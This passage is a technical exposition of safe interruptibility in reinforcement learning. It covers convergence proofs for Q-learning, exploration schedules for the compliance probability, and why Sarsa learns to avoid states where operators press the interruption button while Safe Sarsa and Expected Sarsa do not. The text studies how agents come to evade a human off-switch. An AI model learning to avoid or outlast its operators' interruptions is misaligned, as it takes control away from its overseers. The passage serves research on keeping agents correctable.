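F_t(s, a) = r + γ · max Q_t(s′, ·) − Q*(s, a)

F_t is the error of the target. Its expected value is (HQ_t)(s, a) − Q*(s, a), and H multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the size of this expected value is at most γ‖Δ_t‖. In the interrupted example, the largest error before the update is 0.6, for a in s2. The target for a in s1 is 1.70 and the correct value is 2.0, so its error is 0.3, half the largest error. The target for b in s2 has an error of 0.1. The variance condition holds because the rewards are bounded and F_t depends on the table at most linearly.

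Singh and colleagues count the current state and the executed action as part of the past. Once these are fixed, only the reward and the next state are random, and neither depends on whether the agent or an operator chose the action. So the bound on F_t is the same with and without interruptions.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, proved the original version of the lemma by splitting the error into two parts. One part comes from random deviations of F_t from its expected value, which the shrinking learning rates average out. The other part follows the expected value, which is always smaller than the largest current error. The largest error therefore falls, and the same argument then applies to the smaller error. Singh and colleagues later added the term c_t, which is zero for Q-learning, to handle Sarsa, whose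 targets include random moves that become rarer over time.

### From correct values to a safe policy

So far, the proof has shown that the table converges to Q* with probability 1. The definition of safe interruptibility concerns the base policy, so the proof must also show that the base policy becomes optimal.

In the two-state example, the two closest correct values within a state are 2.0 and 1.9. Once every entry is less than 0.05 from its correct value, the highest entry in each state belongs to the best action. From then on, the base policy loses reward only through its random moves. Starting from s1, the loss is about 0.039 if ε is fixed at 0.1 and about 0.004 if ε is fixed at 0.01. The loss goes to zero as ε does, as the strong version of the definition requires. If two actions are equally good, the agent may keep switching between them, but switching loses no reward.

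As θ_t approaches 1, the agent takes b almost every time it is in s2, so the policy it executes doesn't become optimal, but the definition of safe interruptibility doesn't require that.

The definition also has to hold for every I and π^INT, including those that depend on the agent's whole history. In their section on Markov decision processes, Orseau and Armstrong let both depend only on the current state, but they say this mainly simplifies the proofs. An initiation function that depends on the past changes the policy but not the environment, so H stays the same. The proof also needs schedules for ε and θ_t that allow enough exploration, which Orseau and Armstrong provide separately.

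### Where the convergence theorem comes from

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis and outlined a proof that it converges. Watkins and Dayan gave the full proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). They imagine writing the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from each step of the agent's experience on a card, and stacking the cards in order.

The stack defines a game. To play an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom, the game ends and the player receives the initial Q-value.

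Watkins and Dayan proved that the Q-values in the agent's table are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the Q-values approach Q*. The cards record what the agent did and what happened next, but not why it chose the action. Interruptions can therefore change the mixture of cards in the stack without making any card misleading. Watkins and Dayan also noted that the next state on one card need not be the starting state on the next.

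Jaakkola and colleagues wanted a simpler proof that did not depend on a construction specific to Q-learning. They used stochastic approximation, the theory of estimates that improve through noisy corrections, and in particular a 1956 theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. Their version also explicitly allows the learning rates and the errors F_t to depend on the past. This suits an interruptible agent, because its next action depends on what it has learned and on how its operators have reacted.

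Researchers have recently begun to check such proofs by computer. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) argues that this is worthwhile because convergence proofs in the field are delicate. He lists published results and a textbook with serious errors or gaps. Earlier researchers had verified Dvoretzky's theorem in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, but not Q-learning's convergence. Zhang used another proof assistant, Lean, for what he describes as the first formal verification that Q-learning converges with probability 1 when it learns from a continuous stream of experience.

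The verified theorem covers an agent that follows a fixed policy, with a learning rate of 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1. The policy must eventually bring the agent to every state-action pair, without locking it into a regular cycle. An interrupted agent can satisfy these conditions. For example, if the agent in the two-state example always chooses at random and θ is fixed at 0.9, it takes b with probability 0.95 and a with probability 0.05 in s2. By Zhang's theorem, its table converges to 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.0, the same values as without interruptions.

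Theorem 14 requires more than this, because the agent's policy changes as its table changes, as ε falls and as θ_t rises. Mathematicians have proved on paper that convergence holds for changing policies, but Zhang left this case out of the formal proof and expects that adding it would require major changes to his framework.

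## How much exploration do the proofs need, and how reliably can the agent then be interrupted?

Theorem 14 requires the agent to explore forever and the compliance probability θ to rise to 1, and these requirements conflict wherever an interruption rules out an action. Orseau and Armstrong reconcile them by letting the rates of random exploration and failed interruptions fall slowly to zero. The speed of this decline matters to the operators, who must rely on the button while the agent is still learning.

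### Exploring forever while becoming greedy

Singh and colleagues call a learning policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if it takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always picks the action with the highest Q-value. An ε-greedy policy is GLIE if ε = c/n at the nth visit to a state, for some constant c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent picks a random action with probability 0.005 at its 100th visit to a state.

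Singh and colleagues point out that an agent becomes slower to adapt as its exploration fades, whereas an agent that explores at a constant rate stays adaptable but never settles on the best behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong wanted safe interruptibility for agents that keep adapting to a changing environment, but their theorem covers a fixed environment and an agent that explores less and less.

An interruptible agent has two policies, so Orseau and Armstrong divide the GLIE conditions between them. An interruptible policy is int-GLIE if its base policy becomes greedy in the limit and the interruptible policy visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The interruptible policy must explore because the agent executes it to collect data. Only the base policy has to become greedy, since safe interruptibility is a condition on that policy.

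The agent is least likely to take an action a in a state where I = 1, the interruption policy never picks a, and a doesn't have the highest value in the table. It then takes a only when the interruption fails (probability 1 − θ), the base policy explores (probability ε) and the random choice among m actions lands on a (probability 1/m). The minimum chance of taking a is therefore ε(1 − θ)/m per visit.

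### The Borel-Cantelli lemma

The Borel-Cantelli lemma gives conditions under which an event with a small and shrinking probability still happens infinitely often. Suppose the event has probability p_n at the nth attempt. If the sum of all the p_n is finite, then with probability 1 the event happens only finitely often. If the sum is infinite and the attempts are independent, then with probability 1 it happens infinitely often.

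With p_n = 1/n², the sum is finite, and the probability that the event never happens after the first attempt is 1/2. With p_n = 1/n, the sum is infinite. The probability that nothing happens between attempts 101 and 10,000 is 100/10,000, or 1%, and it falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows. The same holds from any later starting point, so the event keeps happening indefinitely.

A learning agent's attempts aren't independent, because each action changes the table and therefore the later probabilities. So Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma, in which p_n is the probability given everything that happened before. If these conditional probabilities add up to infinity, the event still happens infinitely often with probability 1.

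### Two schedules that work

Proposition 11 gives two ways of setting ε and θ that make the policy int-GLIE. Both use constants c and c′ in (0, 1].

- Visit-count schedule: ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state so far.
- Clock schedule: ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, the same in every state at time t.

Under the visit-count schedule, the two square roots multiply to n, so the agent tries each action on its nth visit to a state with probability at least cc′/(mn). These probabilities sum to infinity because the 1/n series diverges and the constant cc′/m only rescales it. By the extended lemma, the agent takes every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often.

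The proof still has to show that the agent visits every state infinitely often. Suppose it doesn't. There are finitely many states, so the agent must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Every state is reachable from every other, so some action leads, with positive probability, from a state the agent visits infinitely often to one it visits only finitely often. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it also reaches the second state infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The number of visits to each state therefore grows without limit, which sends ε to 0 and θ to 1.

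The schedule ε = c/n is enough without interruptions but fails when θ = 1 − c′/√n. The chance of exploring a given action then falls as 1/n^1.5, and the sum of 1/n^1.5 over all n is finite, about 2.6. With four actions and both constants at (or just below) 1, the agent explores that action about 0.65 times on average over infinitely many visits.

The clock schedule needs a different argument, because ε and 1 − θ keep shrinking while the agent is away from a given state. Let M be the diameter of the environment, meaning that for any two states some policy gets from one to the other in at most M steps on average. By Markov's inequality, that policy arrives within 2M steps with probability at least 1/2. At each step, the agent matches the policy's choice with probability at least ε(1 − θ)/m. With both constants at 1, the probability that it follows the policy to the target state within 2M steps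 and then takes a given action there is roughly a constant divided by (log t)^(4M+2). Any fixed power of log t eventually grows more slowly than t, so these probabilities add up to infinity, and the extended lemma applies again.

Orseau and Armstrong leave out the factor 1/m for the steps along the route, although the agent must randomly choose the right action at each one. Including it changes the constant but not the conclusion.

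The proof concerns only behavior in the limit. With M = 10, the terms 1/(log t)^42 stay below 1/t until t reaches about 10^99. A real agent under this schedule explores far more than the bound guarantees, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

Proposition 11 is slightly stronger than the definition requires, because each schedule works for every initiation function and interruption policy. Designers therefore don't need to know in advance how people will use the button.

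### Compliance and exploration in numbers

This example uses a state with four actions in which the operator always interrupts the agent, and both constants are 1. The last column counts how many times the agent tries an action that the interruption policy never picks and that never ranks best in the table.

| Visits so far | ε | θ | Expected failed interruptions | Expected tries of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
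| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 199 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,999 | 3.6 |

After 10,000 visits, the agent has tried an action that the table doesn't rank best 2.4 times on average, and there is an 8% chance that it has never tried it. Without interruptions, the same ε would give about 50 tries. With interruptions, it takes around 10^17 visits to reach ten expected tries. The action that the table ranks best gets about 191 expected tries in the first 10,000 visits, because the agent takes it on nearly every failed interruption. The agent therefore learns slowly about the actions it underrates, which have the table entries that most need correcting.

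The first row is a problem for safety. With c′ = 1, the agent never complies on its first visit to a state, and it complies only half the time on its fourth. The button is therefore least reliable in states the robot rarely reaches, which could include a cliff edge. A smaller constant makes the agent comply more often. With c′ = 0.1, θ starts at 0.9 and reaches 0.999 by visit 10,000, but the expected number of tries also falls tenfold, from 2.4 to 0.24. The limit theorem holds for either constant.

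The clock schedule avoids the problem with new states because θ depends only on the time, but θ rises very slowly. With c′ = 1, it is 0.93 after a million steps and 0.95 after a billion, and it takes about 10^43 steps to reach 0.99. The agent also explores much more. At step one million, it still has about a 1 in 760 chance per visit of choosing the underrated action in the four-action state, compared with 1 in 4 million at the millionth visit under the visit-count schedule.

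How useful a θ of 0.93 is to an operator depends on the task, because the agent draws afresh at every step whether to follow the interruption. If one successful step back from the edge is enough, the chance of three failures in a row is only about 0.04%. If the robot has to stand still for ten steps, the chance that it does so on all ten is about 47%. If it had to stand still for an hour at one step per second, the base policy would be in control on about 260 of those steps.

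### How fast can compliance rise?

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the interruption probability can approach 1 faster without losing the convergence guarantees. Their own proofs already allow a somewhat faster approach, because the visit-count argument requires only that the product of ε and 1 − θ fall as 1/n, and the two factors can fall at different rates. For example, if ε = 1/n^(1/4) and 1 − θ = 1/n^(3/4), the product is still 1/n, so the expected number of tries after 10,000 visits is still 2.4. But θ is now 0.999 instead of 0.99, and only about 37 interruptions have failed instead of 199. The drawback is that ε is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the base policy makes ten times as many random choices when nobody interrupts it.

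The clock schedule is even more flexible, because its proof works for any fixed power of the logarithm. With 1 − θ = 1/(log t)^5, θ is about 0.999998 after a million steps. On each visit to the four-action state, the agent then has about a 1 in 28 million chance of trying an underrated action. It still learns the right values in the limit, but too slowly to be practical.

The same trade-off is possible with other ways of exploring. Boltzmann exploration picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β makes the policy greedier. Singh and colleagues show that this policy is GLIE if β is log n divided by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. Halving that β keeps every action's probability above 1/(m√n), which, combined with θ = 1 − c′/√n, again gives infinite exploration.

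In a fully interrupted state, however, the agent can take an action outside the interruption policy only when an interruption fails. If 1 − θ falls as 1/n², the expected number of failures is finite, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma the agent never tries such an action again after some point. Any schedule that guarantees convergence there must therefore let infinitely many interruptions fail. After each failure, the agent tries a given underrated action with probability only ε/m. With four actions and ε = 0.1, that means an average of 40 failed interruptions per try, whatever θ is. Raising θ means the agent needs more visits to get the same number of failures.

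### When full compliance does harm

Suppose θ = 1 from the start in the two-state example, where interruptions in s2 force the agent to take b. The agent never takes a in s2, so the table entry for that pair keeps its initial value. If the table starts at zero, the other entries converge to 1.45 for a in s1, 1.80 for b in s1 and 0.90 for b in s2. The agent therefore prefers b in s1 and avoids s2, as the int-optimal policy does.

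The outcome depends on the initial guess. An entry stuck above 1.6 keeps the agent going to s2, which happens to be right. But if a were worthless in s2, an entry stuck at 10 would still send the agent there, and it would try to take a as soon as people stopped interrupting it. Under full compliance, experience can't correct the entry in either case.

θ = 1 is harmless if the interruption policy itself tries every action often enough. An operator who drives the robot by remote control and sometimes chooses each action supplies all the data that Q-learning needs.

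Setting θ = 1 is also harmless if I stays below 1. With I = 0.9 and θ = 1, the base policy is in control on a tenth of the visits. With four actions and ε = 1/√n, each underrated action is then tried about 5 times on average in 10,000 visits, more than the 2.4 in the table. But one interruption in ten now fails, and this rate never falls, so the unreliability has only moved from θ to I.

A more useful case is an operator who doesn't press the button on every visit. If the warehouse robot's table has a single entry for carrying a box from outside, the robot can learn its value in dry weather, even if it always obeys the button in the rain. If the robot's state also records the weather, "outside in the rain" is a separate state in which people always interrupt it, so the value of carrying a box there stays at the initial guess.

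### What interruptions cost in learning time

Research on finite-time guarantees for asynchronous Q-learning gives a rough estimate of how much high compliance slows learning. Asynchronous Q-learning is the usual kind, which updates one table entry per step. The key quantity is μ_min, the long-run share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes this pair as an information bottleneck.

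*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proved a bound on the number of steps needed that grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, a dependence it calls "in general unimprovable". The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer bound by Li and colleagues as the state of the art. When ξ is small, this bound requires about 1/(μ_min · (1 − γ)⁴ · ξ²) steps to bring every entry within ξ of its correct value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

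In the two-state example, an agent whose base policy always chooses at random spends a third of its time in s2. There it takes action a with probability (1 − θ)/2, so μ_min is (1 − θ)/6. With ξ = 0.05, the accuracy at which the table is sure to rank the actions correctly, the formula gives these values.

| θ (held constant) | μ_min | Steps, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 38,400 |
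| 0.9 | 1/60 | 384,000 |
| 0.99 | 1/600 | 3.84 million |
| 0.999 | 1/6,000 | 38.4 million |
| 1 | 0 | no finite bound |

Only the ratios are meaningful, since the formula omits the constants. Each additional nine in θ multiplies the bound by ten. In the last row, the guarantee disappears. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes that this happens for any policy that rules out some actions completely.

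These bounds assume a fixed policy, but an interruptible agent changes its policy as it learns. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) let the policy change with the Q-values. Their agent chooses uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise favours actions with higher Q-values, without being strictly greedy, so each of the m actions has a probability of at least λ = ε/m. The number of steps in their bound grows at least as fast as 1/λ^(4r+2), where r depends on how many steps it takes to get between states.

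In the two-state example r can be 1, so the exponent is 6, and making λ ten times smaller makes the bound at least a million times larger. Nanda and Chen don't consider interruptions, but if the same dependence held for an interrupted agent, whose smallest action probability is ε(1 − θ)/m, raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply the bound by at least a million instead of ten. This estimate may be far too pessimistic, because the bound is an upper limit on the learning time and comes from a very general argument. Nanda and Chen also don't cover the exact ε-greedy policy that Proposition 11 uses, and they knew of no finite-time analysis of it.

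Their second bound, on the quality of the agent's own policy, contains a term that grows with ε². If a designer keeps θ high and compensates with a larger ε, the agent learns the values faster, but its base policy stays further from the best one for as long as ε is large.

### Is it still a failsafe?

When the 2016 paper appeared, one reader objected that such a switch can't serve as a failsafe, because the agent has to ignore it with some non-negligible probability to learn what happens after someone presses it. If θ rises too quickly, the agent learns a biased picture of the world, and if it rises too slowly, the agent is unsafe in the meantime. The reader wasn't sure whether this was a technicality or a fundamental problem.

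Armstrong explained the compromise when he answered questions about θ at the time. He and Orseau defined interruptibility through convergence to optimal behaviour, so the agent has to explore and θ can't be 1. They also wanted people to be able to interrupt the agent in practice, so θ should tend to 1. He said they were still working on the problem.

The objection is correct for a state in which people always interrupt the agent and always force the same action, and the Borel-Cantelli lemma shows that no other schedule avoids it. The theorem also assumes that no damage is permanent, so it doesn't cover the emergencies for which people most want a failsafe, such as those involving a robot that can fall off a cliff and break. If the robot can recover from the fall, the theorem applies only if the robot steps over the edge infinitely often.

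Designers can partly choose when the failures happen, because they also set the initiation function I. They could set I to 0 during supervised practice sessions, with a net under the cliff, and keep θ at 1 the rest of the time. Q-learning would still converge if the sessions continued forever with enough total exploration, and if each action had the same consequences in practice as in real use. A net violates the second condition because it changes where the robot ends up after a fall, so the robot would learn the value of falling into a net.

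## Why does Sarsa fail, and what change repairs it?

Interrupting the robot through its own actions is enough for Q-learning but does not help Sarsa. Suppose the warehouse robot always obeys when the operator signals it in the rain to return empty-handed. If it uses Sarsa and gradually stops making random moves, its learned values are 4.6 for carrying a box and 3.6 for returning empty-handed. It does each on half its trips, so being outside is worth 4.1 and going there is worth 0.9 × 4.1 = 3.69. Going outside has the same value when a human carries the robot inside, and the robot again stays indoors.

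### What Sarsa converges to

Sarsa's target uses the entry for the next action the agent executes. An interruptible agent draws that action from INT^θ(π), so the average target for taking action a in state s is

(H_INT q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from INT^θ(π)

Here π is the ε-greedy base policy. As ε goes to zero, the base policy picks the highest entry, and the table that H_INT leaves unchanged satisfies the second numbered equation in Orseau and Armstrong's paper:

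Q^θ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[θ · I(s′) · (average of Q^θ(s′, ·) under π^INT) + (1 − θ · I(s′)) · max Q^θ(s′, ·)]

In Sarsa's equation, a share θ · I(s′) of the next state's value comes from the action the operator imposes. Q-learning's equation uses only the maximum action value. If I is 0 in every state, the two equations are the same.

For a constant θ, Q^θ is also the value table of the int-optimal policy. The agent cannot control the share of the value determined by the interruption policy, so it can only pick the best action for the remaining share, as the equation describes. Sarsa therefore finds the policy that is best under interruptions, and by Theorem 8 that policy can be one that avoids them.

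Singh and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that never stop exploring. If the agent picks each action with a fixed probability set by the action's rank, Sarsa converges to the best policy available under that restriction. Their example is a three-state task with γ = 0.9. With no exploration, action r in the middle state is worth 75.8 and action l 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, l becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because r leads to a state where a random move is harmful. They present this as an advantage for a robot learning somewhere dangerous, since it avoids places where its own mistakes would do damage, but Sarsa avoids the operator's button for the same reason.

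Once exploration has died out, interruptions can only bias a state's value downward. The agent could have chosen the imposed action itself, so that action's Q-value is never above the maximum. With constant exploration, interruptions can also bias the value upward. If ε is 0.1 and an operator always forces the better of two actions whose values differ by 1, the interruption avoids an average loss of 0.05, and Sarsa learns a slight preference for being interrupted.

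### Lemma 16: the updates pull towards this table

Lemma 16 shows that H_INT brings any table q closer to Q^θ, apart from an error that vanishes. Apply the operator to both tables and subtract. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the average difference between the next state's value under q and its value under Q^θ. That difference has three parts:

- With weight θ · I(s′), the average of q − Q^θ over the interruption policy's actions. An average is never larger than the largest difference between the tables.
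- With weight 1 − θ · I(s′), the difference max q − max Q^θ. If no entry differs by more than 0.1, the two maxima can't differ by more than 0.1 either.
- A remainder from the base policy's random moves, at most ε times the spread of the entries in s′.

The first two weights add up to 1, so together these parts are at most ‖q − Q^θ‖, the largest difference between the tables. Hence

‖H_INT q − Q^θ‖ ≤ γ · ‖q − Q^θ‖ + c_t

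where c_t is the remainder multiplied by γ. It goes to zero because ε does and the entries stay bounded. This is the third condition of the convergence lemma that the Q-learning proof used, with Q^θ in place of Q*.

The paper does not account for changes in θ_t, which change the table Q^θ while the agent learns. This gap is easy to close by taking the table for θ = 1 as the fixed limit and including the effect of the difference between θ_t and 1 in c_t, since that difference also vanishes.

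### Theorem 15: Sarsa gives up the better action

In the two-state example, where interruptions in s2 force the agent to take b, the equation at θ = 1 sets the value of s2 to the value of taking b there. If the agent prefers b in s1, then s1 is worth 1.8. The forced action in s2 earns 0 and leads back to s1, so s2 is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Taking a in s1 is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, which is less than 1.8, so the preference for b is consistent. A preference for a is inconsistent because s1 would be worth 1.33, while taking b there would be worth more, 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.33 = 1.57.

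Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values without interruptions, and people then begin to interrupt it while it continues to learn with Sarsa. Repeatedly applying H_INT with θ = 1 and ε = 0 gives:

| Applications of H_INT | a in s1 | b in s1 | a in s2 | b in s2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
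| 2 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.475 | 1.825 | 1.925 | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| Limit | 1.45 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

One application is enough to reverse the agent's preference in s1. So training the agent to optimality before adding interruptions is safe only if the agent then stops learning or uses a suitable learning rule.

The value 1.45 holds only if the forced action returns the agent to s1. If it kept the agent in s2, a in s1 would be worth only 1.0 at θ = 1, and b's advantage over a would be larger.

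In s1, the int-optimal choice switches to b at θ = 0.3. Sarsa therefore settles on b, with a shortfall of 0.2, whenever θ_t tends to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong finish the proof by referring back to Theorem 8, in which the int-optimal agent never leaves s1. Sarsa sometimes leaves because it keeps exploring. From s2, its base policy would take a and then b forever, which is worth 1.9, so the shortfall there is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Visits to s2 become rarer as ε falls, so the average shortfall tends to 0.2. Sarsa therefore fails even the weak version of safe interruptibility.

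A Q-learning agent that always obeys interruptions can end up with the same values, 1.45 and 1.80, if its table starts at zero, because it never gets to try a in s2. More exploration fixes this. It would not help Sarsa, which has already tried a in s2 often enough to value it correctly at 1.90, given what it will do afterwards. Sarsa avoids s2 because it expects to be stopped from taking a there.

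### Why less and less exploration is not enough

Without interruptions, Sarsa does reach the optimal policy if its exploration is GLIE. Singh and colleagues prove this by writing Sarsa's target as the Q-learning target plus a correction:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′) = [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)] + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, ·)]

The correction is zero when the next action a′ is the greedy one and negative otherwise. Under a GLIE policy, non-greedy actions become rarer over time, so the average correction goes to zero and Sarsa behaves increasingly like Q-learning.

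Under interruption there are two sources of non-greedy actions, and only one of them dries up. In s2 the entry for b is 1.0 below the entry for a, so each time the agent takes b the correction is −0.5. With the schedule ε = 1/√n and θ = 1 − 1/√n, the average correction after n visits to s2 is:

| Visits to s2 | ε | θ | Average correction, no interruptions | Average correction, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
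| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.025 | −0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.0025 | −0.495 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.00025 | −0.4995 |

Requiring θ → 1 makes the agent controllable but also keeps the correction from vanishing. The base policy of an int-GLIE policy becomes greedy in the limit, but Singh and colleagues' theorem requires the executed policy to become greedy. In s2, the executed policy takes b almost every time.

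### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by no longer using the executed action in the target, and they call the result Safe Sarsa. In both algorithms below, π is the ε-greedy policy for the current Q-table, and INT(π) is the interruptible policy.

Sarsa under interruption:

```
draw a from INT(π) in the first state s
repeat:
    execute a; observe reward r and next state s′
    draw a′ from INT(π) in s′
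    Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′,a′)]
    s ← s′;  a ← a′
```

Safe Sarsa:

```
repeat:
    draw a from INT(π) in s
    execute a; observe reward r and next state s′
    draw a′ from π in s′          (for the update only)
    Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′,a′)]
    s ← s′
```

In Sarsa, the a′ of one step becomes the a of the next. Safe Sarsa discards a′ after the update and draws a new action subject to interruption. The agent could instead draw its intended action once, use it in the update, and then execute it unless interrupted. In the 2016 framework the two versions are equally good, because the chance of an interruption depends on the history and not on the action the agent is about to take.

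As in Q-learning, the entry that the agent corrects is still the one for the executed action.

### Theorem 17: Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible

By Theorem 17, the base policy of Safe Sarsa is strongly safely interruptible if the interruptible policy is int-GLIE and the environment, rewards and learning rates meet the same conditions as in the Q-learning theorem. Orseau and Armstrong only sketch the proof, noting that the average target is now the one for Sarsa without interruptions. One can fill in the missing steps using Singh and colleagues' correction term.

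1. Let Δ be the error Q − Q*. The error of the target is the Q-learning error, r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q*(s, a), plus the correction γ · [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, ·)].
2. Given the past, the average Q-learning error is at most γ‖Δ‖, whatever policy chose the action.
3. The agent now draws a′ from the base policy, so it takes a random action with probability ε. The average correction is at most γε times the spread of the entries in s′. The spread stays bounded because the rewards are.
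4. The base policy is greedy in the limit, so ε → 0 and the correction vanishes. The variance is bounded for the same reason as before.
5. By the convergence lemma, the table converges to Q* with probability 1. The base policy becomes greedy with respect to a correct table, so its shortfall goes to zero.

The probability θ affects these steps only through the assumption that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The schedules of Proposition 11 satisfy that assumption even as θ tends to 1, which the definition of safe interruptibility requires.

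Langlois and Everitt later proved the same convergence result for any way of modifying an agent's actions. They call Safe Sarsa "virtual Sarsa" and ordinary Sarsa "empirical Sarsa". They derive the result from a broader theorem in which an arbitrary rule, possibly depending on the table, picks the next action in the target. That theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, where a earns 1, b earns 0 and γ is 0.9, and the rule picks a if the entry for a is above 5, and b otherwise. Always picking a gives that entry the value 10, and always picking b gives it the value 1. Both are consistent with the rule, so there are two possible limits instead of the single limit stated in the theorem. A greedy rule can't cause this, because the maximum of a table never changes by more than the largest change in any entry, so the result for Safe Sarsa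 stands.

If ε stays constant, interruptions don't affect the values Safe Sarsa learns, but its own random moves do. With ε = 0.1 in the two-state example, its values in s1 converge to about 1.97 for a and 1.88 for b, instead of 2.0 and 1.9, so the actions are still ranked correctly. In Singh and colleagues' three-state task, where half the moves were random, constant exploration reversed the ranking.

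### Learning about one policy from another's data

Safe Sarsa is on-policy with respect to the base policy π, because it draws a′ from the same π it is trying to improve. But the data come from INT^θ(π), so it is off-policy with respect to the policy the agent executes.

Safe Sarsa doesn't need to reweight its data to correct for the difference between the two policies, as off-policy methods often do. As in the Q-learning proof, the reward and the next state don't depend on who chose the executed action. The update's only other input is the next action, which the agent can sample itself without executing it.

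This works because the target looks only one step ahead. Many practical agents speed up learning by adding up several real rewards before they consult the table. Suppose the table is correct and the agent takes a in s1, but an operator forces b in s2. The two-step target for a in s1 is then 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.5, which is below both its correct value of 2.0 and the 1.9 for b in s1. Drawing a different action at the end does not help, because the forced action's reward of 0 is already in the sum. Q-learning with the same two-step target would have the same problem. The 2016 theorems cover only one-step updates, and Singh and colleagues warned that their convergence results did not seem to extend naturally to multi-step on-policy methods.

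### Expected Sarsa

Safe Sarsa draws one action from the base policy and uses its entry. Expected Sarsa uses the average entry instead, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)]

If π is greedy, the sum equals the highest Q-value, so Q-learning is a special case of Expected Sarsa, as *Double Q(σ) and Q(σ,λ)* (2017) notes. The paper also notes that Expected Sarsa is on-policy only if the policy in the sum is the one the agent follows. The choice of policy in the sum determines whether the algorithm is safely interruptible.

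The comparison below applies each rule to the interrupted step from the Q-learning example, where the agent goes from s1 to s2 and the operator then forces b. The entry for a in s1 is 1.60, and the entries in s2 are 1.40 for a and 0.60 for b. The parameters are α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9.

| Rule | Value used for s2 | Target | New entry for a in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.570 |
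| Expected Sarsa, averaging over INT(π) | 0.676 | 1.338 | 1.574 |
| Safe Sarsa | 1.40 (95%) or 0.60 (5%) | 1.70 or 1.30 | 1.610 or 1.570 |
| Expected Sarsa, averaging over π | 1.36 | 1.68 | 1.608 |
| Q-learning | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.610 |

Averaging over the interruptible policy computes H_INT without the sampling noise, so the agent learns to avoid s2, as Sarsa does. Averaging over the base policy gives the mean of the two Safe Sarsa outcomes. Orseau and Armstrong do not discuss this version, but the proof of Theorem 17 covers it if the correction in step 3 is an average instead of a random draw.

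Expected Sarsa's updates are less noisy than Safe Sarsa's. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that it converges under the same conditions as Sarsa, and that its updates have no variance in deterministic environments, which allows a learning rate of 1. Safe Sarsa can't use that rate in the two-state example. Even if its table were correct, one exploratory draw of b in s2 would set the entry for a in s1 to 1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, and the agent would prefer b in s1 until it happened to try a again. Some noise remains in Expected Sarsa when outcomes are random. For a constant learning rate and ε-greedy policies, *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that the probability distribution of the Expected Sarsa table converges, though the table itself may keep fluctuating.

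The safe version is also easier to build. Averaging over the base policy requires only the agent's own table and ε, while averaging over the interruptible policy also requires I, θ and the interruption policy. If a programmer adds an interruption mechanism around an existing Expected Sarsa agent without changing its formula for π, the result is the safe version, provided the agent records the action that was executed. Adding the same mechanism to an ordinary Sarsa agent produces the unsafe version, because the executed action is used directly in the next target.

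## Is the dividing line really between on-policy and off-policy learning?

So far, the off-policy algorithm has ignored interruptions and the on-policy one has learned to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* generalizes this pattern, describing off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning as safely interruptible because what they learn does not depend on the policy that generates their data. It describes on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and policy gradient as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

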